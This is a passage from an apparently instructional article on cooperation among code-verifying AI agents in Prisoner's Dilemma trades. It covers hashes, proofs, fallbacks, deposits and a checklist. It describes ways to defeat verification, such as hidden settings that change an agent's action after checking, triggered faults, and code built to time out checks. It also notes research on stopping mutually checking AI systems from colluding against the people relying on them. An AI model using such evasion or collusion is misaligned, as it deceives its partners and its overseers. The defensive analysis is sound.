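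| Reliable, but hardly checks A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 2.10 |
| Unreliable, but checks A well | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

A should defect against the second counterpart and cooperate with the third, even though the second is nearly twice as likely to send its file.

For any Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T > R > P > S, the condition is

$$p\,(R-S) - q\,(T-P) > P - S.$$

In the trade between A and B, both brackets equal 3, so only the difference between p and q matters. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition becomes 3p − 4q > 1, so the difference needed also depends on p. It must exceed 0.5 when p = 1, but only 0.375 when p = 0.5.

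At the standard payoffs, the equilibrium mix of CooperateBot and DUPOC in Step 4 always cooperates with DUPOC and cooperates with DefectBot two-thirds of the time, so the gap is exactly 1/3.

All this assumes that A can't change its action after B has checked its program. If A's firm can still change the action through a hidden setting, B has to treat the cooperating and defecting versions of A alike. Then p equals q, so A does best to defect, and B's designer can work that out. So A's design affects the gap as much as B's does.

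### Accidental faults, controlled faults and unconditional cooperators

Suppose B's program cooperates with programs that cooperate and defects against the rest, except that a fault, such as an outage of its credit service, forces it to defect with probability u. Then p = 1 − u and q = 0, and A should cooperate if u is below 2/3.

Cooperating is therefore better for A even if B is often faulty. A averages 2 − 3u by cooperating, which is 1.85 at u = 0.05 and 0.20 at u = 0.6, and gets 0 by defecting. If B also mistakes one in ten defecting programs for cooperating ones, the gap shrinks to 0.9(1 − u), and the limit on u falls only to 0.63.

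B's firm, however, averages 2(1 − u) + 3u = 2 + u, so it profits from its own fault and may not hurry to repair it.

Now suppose that B's owner can trigger the fault. The owner's average, 2 + u, is highest at u = 1, so A must expect the fault in this trade, however rare it has been. Five faults in a hundred past trades would be useful evidence if the faults were accidental, but an owner can wait for an important trade before triggering one. Both p and q are therefore 0, and A gets −1 if it sends its file. This is the undetectable deviation of Step 1.

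A may not know which kind of fault it faces. Let w be the probability that the owner controls the fault, and suppose an accidental fault happens 5 percent of the time. Then p = 0.95(1 − w), which is above 1/3 when w is below about 0.65. So A could reasonably send its file even if it thinks the owner is more likely than not to control the fault.

A market is unlikely to stay in that state, because as long as partners cooperate, a firm gets 3 if it controls its fault and averages 2.05 if the fault is accidental. Firms therefore have a reason to gain control, and w rises until partners stop cooperating. So A should also consider how hard it would be for B's firm to gain control of the fault.

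If B cooperates unconditionally, p and q are both 1 and the gap is 0, so A does better to defect. Defecting is a shabby way to treat an honest partner, and if A's firm minds that, or if other firms would punish it, the payoffs in the table are incomplete. B's designer can remove A's incentive to defect by making B's cooperation depend on what A does.

### How much knowledge cooperation needs

A rarely knows B's whole program. In Duclaux and colleagues' partial-information experiments (see Step 5), the players are the eight programs from Step 4. Each receives a belief, a probability for each possible opponent, instead of source code.

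The program works out what it would do if it were sure of facing each of the eight candidates. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called caution. Suppose a DUPOC of this kind assigns 70 percent to DUPOC, 15 percent to CooperateBot and 15 percent to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 85 percent, and it cooperates at caution 0.8 but defects at caution 0.9. Unlike the original DUPOC, it can lose its file and get nothing in return, because the opponent may be DefectBot.

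The beliefs come from resemblance: the less a candidate resembles the actual opponent, the lower its probability. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways:

- **Behavioral signals** count the opponents, out of eight, against which two programs act differently. CooperateBot and DefectBot differ against all eight, while OBot and DefectBot differ only against CooperateBot.
- **Syntactic signals** count the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

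Transparency, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty. At t = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the same as for three equally likely programs.

For each level of t, in steps of 0.01, the researchers calculated every equilibrium among the designers. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

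| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioral signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of t = 0.47. At t = 0.48 and above, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but full cooperation also becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. Programs that require certainty before cooperating need complete transparency.

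Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, with three exceptions, all under behavioral signals. They occur at t = 0.03 with caution 0.7, from t = 0.13 to 0.15 with caution 0.8, and from t = 0.34 to 0.37 with caution 0.9. In these cases, the populations never settle but cycle among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both sides cooperate in about a fifth of meetings.

The clean thresholds also depend on the open question in Step 4 about proving that a search has failed. If such proofs are short enough, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some bands of low transparency, with gaps in between.

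A shouldn't use these thresholds for its own trade, because none of the eight programs was written to resemble another while acting differently. If a ninth program always defected but gave off the same signal as DUPOC, a signal that distinguished all the programs except these two would still have a transparency of 0.93. Yet the ninth program would take 3 from anyone who cooperated on seeing that signal. A needs to know whether the programs it can't rule out include one that B's firm would rather run.

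Duclaux and colleagues have the opposite worry from A's. They want to stop AI systems that check one another from colluding against the people who rely on those checks. Their results suggest limiting what such systems can learn about each other.

### Strategies written in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces source code with short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of 60 equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's to choose between them. The players also meet with the roles reversed.

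Payoffs grow with the logarithm of the money, so a second 30 is worth much less than the first. Over both rounds, each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If one takes and the other shares, the taker gets 7.55 and the sharer gets 3.43. These payoffs make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sharing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.68, while the other player's sharing raises it by 3.43, so sharing has the higher expected payoff if the gap between p and q exceeds only about 0.20.

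Nine strategies played each other and themselves, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. These are the top three and the bottom two:

| Strategy | Rule | Shared with | Received a share from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with me | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 59.0 |
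| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 40.4 |

Eight strategies gave Mirror a share and one gave Selfish a share, a gap of 0.78. For each of the two unconditional strategies, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

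Cooperation coalition and Chivalry take from each other, although both share with Mirror and punish Selfish. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards takers, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. So A needs to know whether B's definition of a cooperator includes A, not just that B "cooperates with cooperators".

When two copies of Mirror meet, the rule "share if the other would share with me" is consistent with both sharing and with both taking, and nothing in the document chooses between them. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for two DUPOCs, but here the outcome depends on the judge's disposition, and the judge chose sharing. Glass had two other models judge all 81 decisions again. They agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of them, and every disagreement was about a fine point of who counts as cooperative. If A and B each used their own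 judge, a disagreement like that could make one of them lose its file.

The experiment was easier than A's problem in one respect. The judge carried out each document as written, so nobody could publish one strategy and play another. Attestation could provide the same guarantee if the measured program contained the document, the judging model and its settings. A judge outside that program would bring back the problems of Step 2. In the experiment, safety filters on one of the models blocked eight decisions involving Chivalry's harmless document, and another model had to make them.

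### A small rule around an opaque model

Glass points out that a player loses about five times as much by being misread as by sharing with someone who doesn't share back. In the trade between A and B, the ratio is 3, because A loses 3 if B mistakes it for a defector and withholds B's file, and 1 if A sends its file to a cheat. A's designer therefore has good reason to work on legible cooperation, meaning cooperation that the other side can verify with the means it has.

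Here is one such design, which keeps the language model away from the final choice:

```
def A(partner, proof, trade_form):
    if not valid(proof, partner):          return CANCEL
    if model(trade_form) != "accept":      return CANCEL
    sign("ready")
    if not received_ready(partner):        return CANCEL
    send(real_file)
    return C
```

The proof must show that the partner's program, once it has signed and received the other side's signature, can only send the agreed file. Whether a program has this property depends only on its own text, so A and B can each prove it about the other without predicting the other's decision. This avoids the circularity that required Löb's theorem in Step 4. It also makes defection pointless, because if a program lacks the property, the trade is cancelled and its payoff is 0.

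The rule closes the gap left by Step 5, because nobody has to understand the model to know that it cannot cause a defection. The model can only refuse trades, but if it turns away one good partner in ten, both firms average 1.8 instead of 2. A's firm also gives up the extra profit it could have made from partners who don't check.

The rule doesn't solve Step 4's problem of the last message, which calls for a deposit.

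Using fewer outside values closes much of the gap from Step 2. At Step 2's figure of 95 percent per value, 86 percent of trades go through with three outside values and only 66 percent with eight. But dropping a check exposes the firm to whatever the check was meant to catch. Cancelling a good trade loses A 2 and cancelling a bad one saves it 1, so a check is worth keeping if it stops more than two bad trades for every good one.

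### Fallbacks and proofs

Every check can also fail to give an answer. Critch and colleagues observe that an agent that thinks for a while and reaches no conclusion still takes some action, even if it only waits. The designer should choose that action in advance and write it into the measured program.

Suppose A's check of an honest B times out in 5 percent of trades. If A then defects, A averages 2.05 and B averages 1.85. If A cancels instead, both average 1.90. Cancelling earns A's firm 0.15 less per trade than defecting, but B's designer no longer has to worry that A will defect when a check times out. Cooperating after a timeout is worse, because a hostile designer can write a program so tangled that the check always times out, then defect and collect 3 every time.

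A fixed fallback determines what A does when a reply is missing or a proof budget runs out. It has to come before any step that A can't undo. It also lets outsiders spoil trades. A competitor who overloads the credit service can make A cancel all day, but can't make A lose a file.

Timeouts become rare if each designer supplies a proof with the code, as in Step 3. The proof also establishes how the code will behave. Critch and colleagues name Coq and HOL as existing tools that can check such proofs.

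The designer has to write the proof and revise it with every update that affects it. The machine-checked theory by Duclaux and colleagues took about two months to build and contains some 11,000 theorems and lemmas, but a reader who trusts the checker and its library has to examine only ten definitions to know what the results mean. A proof about a six-line rule should be far shorter.

### Policies written as programs

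The model can also write the agents' policies in advance. In the system of Lin and colleagues (Step 5), OpenAI's o4-mini writes them as source code. One agent's code stays fixed while the model reads it and writes the other agent's code in response. The system runs the new code and returns error messages and game results as text, which the model uses to revise the code. Then the agents swap roles.

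In three small coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best joint outcome. They did so almost at once even in the game that is hardest to learn, where each player loses 30 for a poor match and earns 11 for the best one. In a fourth, harder task, two agents had to cross a grid and pick up food together. Individual runs came close to the best known score, but the average varied widely and fell in the later stages, and at some steps the code didn't run.

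The players in these games succeeded or failed together, so nobody could gain by cheating. Lin and colleagues say that handing over one's complete policy makes sense where there is no incentive to deceive. They did not test the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the method would probably fail as it stands. The model reads the other agent's code while writing a policy, but the finished policy doesn't read that code when it runs. Against a policy that no longer reacts to its opponent, p equals q and the best reply is to defect, so a model that keeps looking for the best reply will end up defecting.

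The approach becomes useful to A if the model writes a conditional rule like the one above, including the check on the partner. The firm can then prove what the rule does, hash it, and leave the model out of the running program. This replaces the problem in Step 5 with the easier one in Step 3. The firm loses the model's judgment in unforeseen cases, where the rule should cancel.

### Deposits that pay out on defection

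None of these designs helps against an operator who controls something that A cannot measure. A deposit can, because it changes what the operator wants. Step 2 described a deposit that a firm gets back only with a receipt for the real file. Suppose now that a forfeited deposit goes to the other firm. If each firm deposits F, the payoffs become, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
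| A cooperates | 2, 2 | F − 1, 3 − F |
| A defects | 3 − F, F − 1 | 0, 0 |

If both firms defect, each receives the other's deposit, so the deposits cancel out. As in Step 2, any deposit above 1 makes cooperation the better choice. At F = 3, a cheated firm ends up with 2, the same as if the trade had gone through. A then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, whatever the values of p and q, so it no longer needs to predict what B will do.

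The third party may not always be able to prove that a firm cheated. If it succeeds with probability d, deterrence requires F to be more than 1/d, and full compensation requires 3/d. At d = 0.6, these values are about 1.67 and 5.

Paying the victim also gives firms a reason to pose as victims. If a missing receipt counts as a defection and A can block B's receipt, A could get both B's file and B's deposit. The third party could destroy forfeited deposits instead, which removes that incentive but leaves real victims with −1.

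Both firms also have to trust whoever holds the money, and the money is tied up while a trade is open. A firm with 1,000 open trades at F = 3 has 3,000 on deposit, which equals the profit from 1,500 successful trades. Small firms may not be able to afford that.

### A checklist before sending the file

A or its designer can work through these checks in order. The right-hand column describes what A would notice if a check had failed or had never really been done.

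| Check | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| Recompute B's hash from the source | The only source for the expected value is B's own firm |
| List what the hash leaves out | A prompt, adapter or settings file loads after the measurement |
| Name who controls each outside value | The forecast treats as random a value that B's operator can set |
| Find the fallback for each missing answer | The program defects or cooperates by default instead of cancelling |
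| Establish what the code does on every allowed input | The evidence is that a reader or a test found nothing wrong |
| Test a model on realistic trades | The test forms look different from real ones, or the firm reports only its best result |
| Estimate q as well as p | B's program never uses A's hash or source code |
| Make sure that B can verify A | A's own firm can still change A's action after B's check |
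| Confirm that the evidence is current | The nonce is old, the saved-state counter is wrong, or B has signed twice for one trade |
| Compare p − q with the payoffs of this trade | The calculation uses the usual 1/3 although the file is worth more or less than usual |

How A should respond to a failed check depends on who could exploit the failure. If the cause is an accident, A can lower p and recalculate. If B's operator could exploit the failure, A should set p to 0 for that route, and cancel unless a deposit covers the loss.

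Some failures show up only over many trades. Suppose A expects an accidental fault in 1 percent of trades and sees two defections in the first 20. If the forecast were right, two or more defections in 20 trades would happen less than 2 percent of the time, so A should stop and look for the cause.

The pattern of the defections can matter more than their number. Five defections in 100 trades may be bad luck. But the odds that all five would fall among the ten most valuable trades by chance are about 1 in 300,000, so if that happens, A should assume that somebody is choosing when to defect.

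A's designer should also watch for partners that cancel on A. If many start cancelling just after A's firm releases an update, they probably still have the old hash or proof.
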